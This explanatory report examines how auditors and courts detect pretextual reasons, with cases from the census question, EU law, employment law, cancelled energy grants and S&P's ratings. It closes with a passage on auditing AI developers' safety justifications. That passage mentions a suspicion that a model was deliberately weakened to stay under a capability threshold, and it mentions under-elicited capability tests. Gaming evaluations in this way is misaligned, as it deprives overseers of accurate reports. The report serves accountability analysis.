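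These documents and the testimony showed that Ross's staff had started work on the question about a week after he arrived in 2017, with no sign that they were thinking about voting rights. His policy director tried to get the part of the Justice Department that runs the immigration courts, and then the Department of Homeland Security, to ask for the data. He turned to the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers only after both attempts had failed. The Justice Department showed little interest until Ross contacted the attorney general. Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the request that Ross later cited as his reason. After sending it, the Justice Department declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

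Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. He and the four other conservative justices held that Ross had the power to add the question and that the evidence before him could support that decision. But Roberts joined the four liberal justices in finding that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the matter back to the Commerce Department. Ross might therefore have won by giving his real reason, provided it was lawful. The administration dropped the question the following month.

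The majority did not say what the real reason was. It needed only to find that the stated reason did not explain the decision, just as an auditor can report a mismatch without naming its cause. Roberts also accepted that officials often arrive with policies in mind, look for allies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis. Unstated reasons alone would not have invalidated Ross's decision. It failed because the only reason he gave appeared to have played almost no part in it.

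Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He thought the evidence showed ordinary policymaking, which a suspicious judge could arrange to look like a conspiracy. He warned that opponents of any policy would now have a strong incentive to build such stories. Justice Samuel Alito argued separately that courts had no power to review the decision.

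Thomas was right that each fact had an innocent explanation. Departments do help each other draft letters, for example. The Justice Department's refusal to discuss better data is harder to explain, because a department that wanted the data for its own work would surely have wanted the best available.

### Misuse of powers in EU law

EU courts examine purpose more directly. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them annul a measure for "misuse of powers", which occurs when an institution acts exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one, or to avoid a procedure the treaties prescribe. Challengers have to show this with objective, relevant and consistent evidence, and few succeed.

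In *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), Franco Giuffrida challenged an appointment made by the Council, which represents the member governments. He had lost an internal competition for the post to a colleague who was already doing the job. The Council admitted that it had organised the competition to give that colleague the post. The European Court of Justice annulled the appointment because a recruitment competition is supposed to find the best candidate.

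The words "exclusively or mainly" mean that a minor hidden purpose does not invalidate a measure. They also require judges to rank an institution's purposes, which is difficult without an admission like the Council's.

### Tests that work without an admission

In contract protests, GAO mostly asks whether the published terms cover what the evaluators considered, as in *DAS Federal*, rather than what their purpose was. The protester therefore does not have to show that anyone lied.

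US Transportation Command awarded a $7.2 billion contract for moving service members' household goods to American Roll-On Roll-Off Carrier Group (ARC), the most expensive of three bidders. According to Federal News Network (2020), GAO found that the command had credited ARC with a strength for a capability that it criticised in a rival bid from HomeSafe, although both offered essentially the same benefit. The command had also told the other two bidders that their prices seemed high, when they were lower than ARC's. HomeSafe responded by cutting its price, and later said it would have spent more on technical quality if it had known how little price mattered.

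The command gave ARC's operational approach a 7 and HomeSafe's a 1, but it had kept only cursory notes of the bidders' oral presentations and had trouble showing how it arrived at its scores. GAO told it to evaluate the bids again. These findings are serious, but they do not establish that anyone wanted ARC to win.

Employment law has to deal with hidden reasons because the same dismissal can be lawful or unlawful depending on why the employer did it. US courts often use a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The worker first presents basic facts that suggest discrimination, such as that he was qualified for a job but the employer rejected him and kept the job open. The employer then gives a lawful reason, and the worker can try to show that it is a pretext.

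A company refused to rehire Percy Green, a black mechanic, and gave as its reason that he had taken part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. The Supreme Court said that evidence that the company had rehired white workers who had done something comparable would be especially relevant to whether this was the real reason. Bank examiners use the same logic when they compare loan files.

Courts also look for explanations that change over time and for departures from the employer's usual procedure. Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An employer who first mentions budget cuts and later poor performance may have had both in mind, and a skipped disciplinary hearing is weak evidence at a firm that usually skips them.

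A worker can disprove the employer's stated reason and still lose the case. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved an employer's reasons for dismissing a black supervisor but thought personal hostility, rather than race, might explain the dismissal. The Supreme Court held that the supervisor was not automatically entitled to win. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), it added that a jury may still infer discrimination from the worker's initial evidence combined with the employer's false explanation.

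### The cancelled energy grants

In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced a "case-by-case" review of some Biden-era grants. On 1 October, the first day of a government shutdown, Russell Vought, who runs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), posted that the government was cancelling nearly $8 billion for "the Left's climate agenda". He listed 16 affected states, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

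The Energy Department announced the next day that it had ended 321 awards for 223 projects, saving about $7.56 billion. It said the projects did not do enough for the country's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not give taxpayers a positive return. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics* reports that Wright called the cuts "business decisions". (The true number was 315, because six of the awards had ended months earlier. Later court documents give 314 or 284.)

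The City of Saint Paul, Minnesota, and five organisations sued over seven of the grants, worth $27.6 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) describes several signs of pretext. Under a programme to strengthen the electricity grid, the department had cancelled projects only in states that voted for Harris. In a methane-monitoring initiative in Appalachia, it ended awards to grantees in California and Illinois but kept substantively identical ones in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. The first termination letters also had "Department of Energy" typed at the top instead of the official letterhead, and identical letters on letterhead followed a week later. The letters may only show haste, but the different treatment of similar grants is much harder to explain.

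At a hearing in December 2025, a government lawyer argued that the president could cancel every discretionary grant to states that had voted against him, according to Law360's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota et al v. Wright et al*. The government then agreed that a primary reason for selecting the seven grants in the case was their location in "Blue States", which tend to elect Democrats, and that the grants were comparable to others it had left in place elsewhere.

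Judge Amit Mehta ruled for the grantees on 12 January 2026. They had brought only constitutional claims, so he applied the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection rather than the *Chenery* rule. The Supreme Court had recently found that district courts lacked jurisdiction over similar challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to contest agency decisions. Equal protection requires that when the government treats two groups differently, the distinction must at least be rationally related to a legitimate purpose.

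The government usually passes this test easily, since it may offer any rational ground, including one it did not mention at the time. Its stated purpose in this case was to align grants with the department's priorities. Mehta accepted that purpose as legitimate, but saw no reason why ending a grant in a state that voted for Harris would serve those priorities better than ending a comparable grant elsewhere, and the government's lawyers suggested none. They compared the cuts to pork-barrel spending, but Mehta answered that such spending can be rationally related to a legitimate purpose, even when it benefits only one district.

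Mehta stressed that his ruling was narrow and that political considerations do not automatically make a decision unconstitutional. He also distinguished the case from an earlier one where a judge held that an allegation of pretext could not defeat an otherwise rational ground for government conduct. The grantees won because the government admitted its criterion and could not justify it, so the court did not have to find that the October announcement was dishonest.

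A department spokesman said officials disagreed with the ruling and had evaluated the awards individually, according to TribLive's *Court says Trump administration illegally blocked $7.6B in clean energy grants*. Wright told Congress in April that the department would appeal, but it never did, according to the Daily Herald's *DOE head says agency didn't punish blue states*. On 11 June, Mehta restored another 11 grants, worth $82.1 million, after the government again accepted the same facts.

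The fullest admission came on 15 July, in a separate case brought by University of California researchers. Reason's *The Energy Department admits the OMB canceled grants* (2026) reports that the Energy Department had recommended ending 624 grants and that OMB cut the list to 284. All but one of the 284 involved a state that had voted for Harris and had two senators who sit with the Democrats. The 340 grants that survived all involved states that had voted for Trump or had at least one Republican senator. Jeff Novak, a senior lawyer at the department, wrote that the selection was "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state".

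ExchangeMonitor's *Federal judge overturns DOE's cancellation of several clean energy grants* (2026) reports that Wright had told a House committee in June that politics played no part in "our review process", and that the choice of awards to announce was "not made by our department". This may be accurate about the department's own list, since Novak wrote that its programme offices had not considered how states voted. But McDonald (2026) has good reason to call the statements hairsplitting in *Wright's Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States*. Even if poor economics put all 624 grants on the list, they cannot explain why 284 lost their money and 340 kept it. The state's politics may have been only one cause of each termination, but it distinguished the terminated grants from those that survived.

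### What a concession proves

The government's admissions grew stronger over seven months.

| Date | What the government accepted |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Location in a Blue State "influenced" the selection |
| Late December 2025 | Location was "a primary reason" |
| June 2026 | It would not contest that location was "a primary reason" |
| July 2026 | The selection rested "solely" on the state's political identity |

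These concessions were stipulations, agreements to treat certain facts as settled in a lawsuit, which the court relies on without testing. Stipulations can also be limited to one case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Institute of Chemical Engineers v. Wright*, the government made its June concession "solely for purposes of this litigation", and the grantees gave up their claim to legal fees in return. The department could therefore keep denying the same fact in public. In August it said it had based none of the terminations on political considerations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump energy chief lied to Congress about canceled clean energy funds* (2026) reports.

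By conceding, the government avoided discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents and testimony to the other. Experts quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Trump Administration Has Repeatedly Confessed in Court to Withholding Money* (2026) suspected the records might have revealed something worse. A party that badly wants to keep its records private might concede something exaggerated or even false, so a concession is usually weaker evidence than a candid document from the time of the decision.

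There are good reasons to believe this one. The government lost two cases because of it, and it led two Democratic members of Congress to ask the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against Wright for his testimony. It is also consistent with Vought's list of states and the treatment of comparable grants, neither of which depends on what the lawyers agreed. The July filing also gives a specific account of how 624 grants became 284, and lawyers risk punishment for knowingly making false statements to a court.

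But the concession does not establish who at OMB drew up the final list, what instructions they had, or why they wanted to cut grants in those states. According to *Reason*'s headline, the aim was to punish Trump's opponents, which goes further than Novak's account of the criterion. There is other evidence for that aim. The day before the shutdown, Trump said that the government could do things during it that were "bad for" Democrats, including "cutting programs that they like", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*.

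A concession also does little for people outside the case. The January and June rulings restored 18 awards worth about $110 million, a tiny part of the announced total. Other grantees have had to bring their own lawsuits, and *Energy Dept. Sued Again Over 'Blue State' Grant Terminations* (Muyskens, 2026) reported a new one in September.

### The inspector general's audit

An audit could investigate what the lawsuits left out. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2025) told members of Congress in a letter dated 15 December 2025 that it had announced an audit of how the department cancels financial assistance, and whether the cancellations were "in accordance with established criteria". CT Mirror reported the government's first admission in court that same week. The Inspector General's office promised to share its findings when it finished, but it does not appear to have published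 any yet.

The inspector general oversees the Energy Department, but the White House budget office (OMB) made the selection. If the auditors examine only the department's reviews of individual grants, they may find that staff followed the criteria and miss how OMB chose among the results.

To avoid this, the auditors could trace all 624 grants from the department's first assessment to the final list. They could also check whether the reasons given in October fit each cancelled project. This would test whether the department's original list followed its own criteria, which the July filing does not address. But if those criteria amount to little more than "priorities", almost any cancellation could satisfy them.

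### Several motives and better pretexts

Critics of this kind of review object that officials may lawfully have several motives, and courts largely agree. Roberts and Mehta both said so, and EU judges look for the main purpose. The Supreme Court offered a practical test in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), about a teacher who lost his job partly because he had telephoned a radio station. The school board could still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without considering the call, which resembles how an auditor tests whether an error was decisive.

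Another objection is that officials learn from judicial review to write better pretexts. A more careful commerce secretary could have given several broad reasons for the citizenship question and left fewer emails. After losing in 1943, the SEC reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and the Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. The SEC may well have believed its new explanation, but another agency could do the same with an explanation it didn't believe.

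To hide the pattern in the energy grants, OMB would have had to spare some projects in Democratic states or cancel some in Republican ones, not just write better. If it had also ended 60 of the 340 grants that survived, the government would have cut every grant in one group and 18% of those in the other, a difference an auditor could still easily detect. But a court might have upheld the cuts if the government had also offered a plausible economic reason and admitted nothing, because equal protection usually requires only a rational basis.

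The objection therefore applies more strongly to courts that defer to a well-written explanation than to auditors who can compare the files. Auditors can also test a published reason later. If a department says it ended a project for being uneconomic, they can ask why it kept another with worse figures.

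## How have companies been caught applying criteria other than those they published?

Most companies can change how they make decisions without telling anyone, but credit rating agencies in the United States are legally expected to follow their own methods. In January 2015 the SEC penalised Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three largest agencies, for telling investors that it had rated bonds one way when it had rated them another. The case is unusually well documented because one manager, Barbara Duka, contested the charges against her. The administrative judge's decision, *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (SEC, 2017), draws on internal emails, spreadsheets and nine days of hearings.

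### Bonds made from mortgages

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely investors are to receive what they are owed. S&P's highest rating is AAA. Commercial mortgage-backed securities are bonds made from a pool of loans on buildings such as offices, shops and hotels. Borrowers' payments go first to holders of the top bonds, while holders of the bottom bonds take the first losses. If the loans total $100 million and the AAA bonds make up the top $80 million, the pool has to lose more than $20 million before AAA investors lose anything. That 20% cushion is called credit enhancement.

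The bank issuing the bonds pays for the ratings. It tends to hire the agencies that require the smallest cushion against losses, because a smaller cushion lets it sell more of the bonds as AAA, at higher prices. An agency therefore has a reason to loosen its standards, although investors will stop trusting its ratings if it does this too often.

After the financial crisis damaged its reputation, S&P hired Mark Adelson as chief credit officer and began to explain its methods more fully. Adelson wanted an outside analyst using those methods to come within one grade of S&P's rating at least half the time. Investors also want an agency to be consistent, partly because the agency keeps reviewing bonds after they are sold. If the reviewers use a stricter method than the team that first rated a bond, the bond can lose its rating even though nothing has happened to the loans behind it.

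### One ratio, two formulas

The debt service coverage ratio is a property's annual income divided by its annual loan payments. In S&P's model, a loan generally defaulted if this ratio fell below 1 and the property was worth less than the loan. The more defaults the model predicted, the larger the cushion S&P required.

S&P calculated the annual payments by multiplying the loan by a percentage called the loan constant. For a $10 million loan on a building that earns $1 million a year, a constant of 8.5% gives payments of $850,000 and a ratio of income to payments of 1.18, while a constant of 7% gives $700,000 and 1.43. On a 30-year loan with equal monthly payments, a constant of 7% corresponds to an interest rate of 5.75%, and 8.5% to about 7.6%, so using the higher constant is like assuming an interest rate nearly two percentage points higher.

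In June 2009 S&P published a table of constants, ranging from 7.75% for apartment buildings to 10% for hotels. These were usually higher than borrowers' actual payments, to allow for hard times. For deals in 2011, Duka's team instead used the average of the published constant and the actual one, unless the actual one was higher. If the borrower in the example pays 7%, the average is 7.75% and the ratio is 1.29. Suppose a modeled downturn cuts the building's income to $800,000 and its value below the loan. Using the average instead of the published constant then raises the ratio from 0.94, which counts as a default, to 1.03, which doesn't.

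Between February and July 2011, S&P used the average to give six deals final ratings and two others preliminary ratings, but its reports to investors showed ratios calculated with the published constants. On the first deal, from Morgan Stanley, S&P privately told the bank that the ratio was 1.33 with a constant of 7.62%. Its public report gave 1.20 and 8.46%, although the cushion in that report came from the laxer calculation using 7.62%. Multiplying each ratio by its constant gives an income of about 10.1% of the loans in both cases, so S&P had changed only the constant.

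SEC enforcement staff compared the AAA cushions under the two methods. The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2017) gives the figures for the six rated deals, and its *Division of Enforcement's Motion for Partial Summary Disposition* gives those for the Goldman Sachs deal.

| Deal | Cushion using the average | Cushion using published constants | S&P's fee ($ million) |
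|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley C1 | 23.29% | 29.11% | 1.97 |
| Freddie Mac K701 | 14.59% | 22.09% | 0.71 |
| JP Morgan C3 | 16.42% | 21.57% | 1.45 |
| Freddie Mac K11 | 12.03% | 16.40% | 0.71 |
| Freddie Mac K13 | 10.00% | 15.49% | 0.71 |
| JP Morgan C4 | 18.83% | 23.77% | 1.45 |
| Goldman Sachs GC4 (withdrawn) | 14.50% | 20.50% | – |

The SEC later said the change cut the cushion by 25% to 55%. Those percentages use the smaller cushion as the base, so they measure how much larger it should have been. Relative to the cushion under the published method, the cut was 20% to 35%.

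### What had S&P promised?

S&P's 2009 article explained its criteria poorly. The table of constants described an imaginary "archetypical" pool with a 19% cushion, and S&P did not say that analysts would also use them for real loans. A worked example elsewhere in the article used a loan's actual payments. Adelson himself called the article "lousy". Managers decided at a July 2009 meeting that analysts would use the table, but did not publish that decision.

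An auditor would have trouble establishing the stated criterion from the 2009 article alone, but the reports on individual deals are much clearer. In the Morgan Stanley report, S&P told investors that its ratios used stressed constants of 8.25% to 10%. Duka pointed to another sentence, which said S&P would "consider both the loan's actual debt constant and a stressed constant". But no reader could tell from this that S&P had averaged the two constants, and the figures in the same report indicated that it hadn't.

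### How investors' questions exposed the change

S&P published its report on the Goldman Sachs deal on 12 July 2011. Investors noticed how small the cushions were, and one called them "stunning". Another asked David Jacob, who ran the division that rated such bonds, how S&P could rate 96.25% of the deal BBB or better. Jacob started asking questions internally, and Adelson heard of the problem from a journalist. S&P withdrew both preliminary ratings on 28 July. The banks behind the Goldman Sachs deal raised its AAA cushion to 20%, close to what the published constants would have required.

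On 5 August S&P announced that it had been averaging two coverage ratios. It corrected this 11 days later, explaining that it had averaged the constants. In the example above, averaging the ratios gives 1.30 and averaging the constants gives 1.29, so an auditor would need precise figures to tell the formulas apart.

Investors in 2011 had the wrong account of how S&P had reached its ratings, even though the laxer method may have been the better one. S&P's analysts argued that nearly all the loans had fixed interest rates, so a downturn would not raise the payments, and that the model already allowed for lower income. S&P's new criteria in 2012 used actual constants.

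### What the internal controls missed

S&P had separated the people who rated bonds from those who maintained the criteria and checked the ratings. On 14 December 2010, Duka and a colleague discussed the constants with Frank Parisi, the officer then responsible for interpreting the criteria. Parisi told them to document any change. Nobody took notes. Parisi denied approving the average, but the judge concluded from later emails that he had. Because they treated the average as an interpretation of the criteria, it did not go through the five-step process for changing the criteria.

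Other people then had a chance to catch the problem. Duka told a quality officer in January 2011 that her team had looked at both constants, and the officer said she would find the reports herself. Reviewers of the rating model wrote in June that it used a "combination" of constants, though they may have been checking an older version of the spreadsheet. Nobody who received their report, including Adelson, objected. Parisi's successor received emails in April and May that plainly described a 50/50 blend.

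The committees that approved ratings saw the model on a screen, but the internal file for each deal recorded the published constants. Analysts often copied text from earlier deals, and one blamed "sloppiness". Recomputing a single deal's ratio from the spreadsheet and comparing it with the public report would have revealed the mismatch.

### The case against Duka

SEC staff accused Duka of loosening the method to win business and then hiding the change. They said S&P had won one such deal in 2010 and eight afterwards, and her monthly reports did mention deals lost because of S&P's criteria. Adelson testified that Duka told him she had left out the average to avoid explaining why S&P treated new and existing bonds differently. Duka did not clearly remember the conversation, but thought she had probably said that the explanation belonged in a criteria document.

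She argued in her defence that her analysts had persuaded her the published constants made no sense, that Parisi had approved the change, and that she reviewed the reports mainly for style. Her emails also made it hard to believe that she was desperate for business. In December 2010 she wrote that she needed help "NOW", and in January she considered turning deals away.

The judge found no evidence of a commercial motive and dismissed the fraud charges that required intent. But he found her negligent because she had agreed to disclose the change and failed to make sure it was disclosed. He censured her and imposed a $7,500 penalty.

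In 2018 the Supreme Court held in another case, *Lucia v. SEC*, that the SEC had not properly appointed its judges, which entitled Duka to a new hearing. She settled that December instead. The SEC again found only negligence and set the same penalty (*In the Matter of Barbara Duka*, 2018). Duka neither admitted nor denied the findings.

S&P's settlement gives a different explanation. According to Mondaq's summary of the main order against the company, S&P meant the new method to attract banks that wanted smaller cushions. The judge's finding about Duka deserves more weight, because he heard 18 witnesses and nobody tested the settlement at a hearing. But he was judging only her conduct, and others at S&P could have welcomed the change for commercial reasons. The evidence that S&P applied criteria other than those it published is very strong, but the evidence that its stated reasons were a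 pretext is disputed.

### The duties S&P broke

In 2010, Congress added the most relevant duty, which requires a rating agency to "establish, maintain, enforce, and document" effective internal controls over adherence to its rating methods. SEC rules also require the agency to keep records of those methods and to record why a final rating differs materially from the one its model produced. But Congress does not let the SEC choose the methods, so S&P could have adopted the average openly.

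The duty to maintain controls helps a regulator because it can prove a breach without proving anyone's motive. The SEC treated the same omission in eight reports as proof that S&P's controls had failed. The rule about differences from the model is harder to apply here because Duka's team had changed the model itself, so its output may well have matched the final ratings. An earlier judge dismissed that charge against her.

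The SEC (2015) announced three orders requiring S&P to pay more than $58 million, and settlements with New York and Massachusetts for another $19 million. The order on the 2011 ratings made up $42 million of this. According to JD Supra, that was a $35 million penalty plus $7 million in repaid gains and interest, about what S&P had earned in fees from the six deals. S&P also agreed not to rate this type of security for a year. According to SEC Actions, it admitted certain facts but not that it had broken the law.

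### The Great Depression study

The second order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Standard & Poor's Ratings Services* (2015), concerned S&P's 2012 attempt to return to this market. S&P proposed a cushion of about 20% for AAA bonds in a typical deal. To support that figure, it published a study suggesting that commercial mortgages lose about 20% in conditions like the Great Depression.

The study's author first calculated losses above 50%, then about 29.5% when he completed his independent analysis. He wrote in his notes that the committee was considering 20% and that he was "not sure of justification". After talking to the team that rated these bonds, he excluded defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve, many of which had the worst losses. This brought the result into line with the proposed 20%.

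S&P did not properly disclose that choice. It also did not make clear that many of the loans had escaped the worst of the Depression, or that the underlying data discounted losses, which made them smaller. The author told a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch". The committee was already considering 20% before he finished, so his study looks much more like an after-the-fact justification than the source of the figure. S&P paid $15 million and agreed to retract the article, without admitting or denying the findings.

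### The residential ratings

S&P also departed from its published method when it reviewed existing bonds backed by home loans. The third order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Standard & Poor's Ratings Services* (2015), covers about 150 deals that S&P reviewed between October 2012 and January 2014. Under its published criteria, S&P was supposed to assume a loss of 40% of the loan when certain older, high-quality loans defaulted. For pools made up mainly of loans with short repayment periods, analysts usually assumed 20%. If 10% of the loans default, this lowers the expected loss from 4% of the pool to 2%.

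S&P's criteria allowed extra analysis in "limited circumstances", which it expected to arise in less than 10% of cases. Although 150 deals were only 3% of the roughly 5,000 it had to review, the analysts were applying a different assumption to a whole class of loans, and they continued after senior criteria staff told them that the exception was for unique situations. Only three press releases meaningfully explained the departure, and S&P's internal files reproduced the published table.

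An employee complained in February 2013 that the published assumptions were too high for these loans. S&P's compliance department treated the complaint as a disagreement about analysis. Soon after closing its inquiry, the department learned that the team had already used lower assumptions in more than 100 reviews. S&P itself later reported the problem to the SEC, which helps explain why the penalty was only $1 million. It agreed to track every departure from its criteria and to announce them prominently at the start of the relevant reports.

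### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have a related duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal or tell them how to request those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, as it stood in 2025, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

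Lenders must also give specific reasons when an algorithm scores the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance, but only Congress can repeal the requirement in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Identifying the principal reason can still be difficult because the commentary accepts more than one method. For example, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a refused applicant scored 20 for income and 15 for credit history. People who just passed averaged 28 for income and 21 for credit history, so income was the larger shortfall by that comparison. All applicants averaged 30 and 35, which makes credit history the larger one. An honest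 lender could list either reason first, so an auditor needs to know which comparison it used.

Unlike S&P, a lender does not have to publish its method in advance. Its duty is to describe the factors behind each refusal accurately.

### What outsiders could not have found

Investors could see that the Goldman Sachs cushion was small, but not why. Better buildings or smaller loans relative to their value might have justified it, and S&P did not publish the details of its models. From March 2011, its reports included separate tables of ratios using actual and published constants, but readers did not know that S&P had averaged the two. Eight deals would also have been too few to work out the formula statistically. The banks could compare S&P's private figures with the public reports, but they had little reason to complain about a smaller cushion.

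S&P's spreadsheets and emails showed the average. A reader of the Great Depression article could have questioned its assumptions, but the earlier estimate of 29.5% was in the author's notes. A refused borrower usually has even less information, since the letter gives the reasons but not the scoring model or other applicants' files. A bank examiner can obtain the model and the files, rerun the score and check whether the stated reasons fit it.

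## What would an audit of an AI developer's safety justification test?

An auditor could check an AI developer's decision to release a model much as a bank examiner checks a refused loan. The developer usually publishes which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tested for them, and why the results justified the release. The audit would test whether the developer actually based its decision on those reasons.

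### Where developers state their criteria

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These policies contain most of the stated criteria. For example, OpenAI treats a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

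A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. It usually gives the fullest account of a release decision, but the developer may revise it later. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several changes that Anthropic made after publication. One lowered a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a commitment about models more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic explained that the new wording matched the Opus 4.5 card. Adding "frontier" narrows the commitment, so an auditor would check the new wording against a saved copy of that card.

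Developers also publish risk reports, which can cover several models at once. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The safety case has eight main claims and deals with misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Claim 3 is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four narrower claims support it, covering Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received, and its tests of the models themselves.

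This structure lets an auditor see which evidence each conclusion depends on. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it accepted that the model's greater capability weakened the last of those four supports. But it said its conclusions had more support than they needed, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An auditor could check whether Anthropic had already said in August that Claim 3 would hold without that support. If Anthropic first said so in November, this might be an after-the-fact justification.

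### One justification, taken apart

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) gives reasons for two conclusions. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to making new ones. It also says the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and that the company's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

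Each conclusion depends on factual claims that an auditor could check separately.

| Part of the justification | Record to request | Mismatch it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and its date | Every dated version of the framework, including drafts | The developer moved the threshold after seeing results |
| Evaluations run | Logs of all test runs, including abandoned ones | The developer left out unfavourable tests |
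| Checkpoint tested | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions | The developer released a different version |
| Effort to draw out the capability | Prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts | Testers tried less hard than the developer claimed |
| Scoring | The model's answers, grading instructions and grading software | Graders used a different standard from the published one |
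| Rule from result to decision | The test plan and the memo that applies it | Staff chose the rule after seeing the results |
| Who decided | Dated minutes, approvals and emails | Someone made the decision before the assessment |
| Exceptions | Requests for exceptions, with reasons and approvals | Staff used an exception as the normal rule |

For Opus 5.5, it matters when Anthropic set its thresholds, because it had recently changed them. Its August risk report describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and the Opus 5.5 card gives conclusions on both a month later. Even if a developer changes its thresholds openly, an auditor would want to know which test results the developer had when it chose the new wording.

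An audit would also look for evaluations that the developer ran but didn't report. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 equals or beats two earlier models "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card", which leaves open whether Anthropic ran others. There are good reasons to leave out a test, such as a broken task, so the auditor would check whether staff recorded the reason before they knew the score.

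Identifying the checkpoint is hard because a developer saves many versions of a model during training and can release one version in several forms. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The auditor therefore needs both a fingerprint of the model and a record of the safeguards in place during each test.

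METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, according to thezvi. If the early version fell below a capability threshold, the released one presumably does too, so the test can still support that claim. The test is weaker evidence of how the released model behaves, because later training can introduce new faults. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

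A low score can mean that the model lacks a capability or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. When Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan a covert influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training, which is less likely to refuse. An auditor could check whether the testers took similar precautions in the weapons tests.

The rule that leads from results to a decision is often the hardest part to identify. Anthropic's reasoning on CB-2 is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 came out three weeks earlier, so an auditor could check whether Anthropic had already identified those weaknesses and whether Opus 5.5's results show them. But the auditor still wouldn't know how many of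 them a model must overcome before CB-2 applies. thezvi makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2 and asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind.

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model raise a different question about the rule: what finding triggers the safeguards? OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It cited expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. At the launch, its *Safety overview* said that Astra "meets" the threshold. A developer may be unable to rule out a capability without having shown that the model has it, so an auditor would need to know which of these findings the rule requires. The auditor could also check the dates of the results, the experts' opinions and the decision to see whether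 events happened in the order OpenAI gave.

Exceptions can make a developer more cautious or less. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. An auditor would still want to know who approved the exception and what would end it. S&P's analysts relied on an exception for "limited circumstances" in about 150 reviews.

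### "Observe or expect"

The Mythos 5.2 release shows how much can depend on a threshold's wording. Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a specified acceleration in progress. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in the system card that using the model internally did not double the overall pace of its AI research. A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

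These statements are compatible if the first is about what Anthropic had observed and the second is about what it expected. An auditor would ask when Anthropic began to expect the acceleration. If Anthropic was already forecasting it before the release on 9 November, it had met its own threshold by then, and a judgement that it had not would have applied only the "observe" half of the rule. Dated forecasts and drafts of the S-1 could show when the expectation began.

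thezvi also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model at AI research to keep it under the threshold. His evidence is that the earlier version was stronger, which ordinary changes late in training could also explain. Even if he is right, this would not be a mismatch on the "observe" half of the rule, because a weakened model that falls below a threshold really is below it.

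### A constructed audit

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds on at least 20% of a set of 200 dangerous tasks. The developer reports that its new model succeeded on 36 tasks, or 18%, and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

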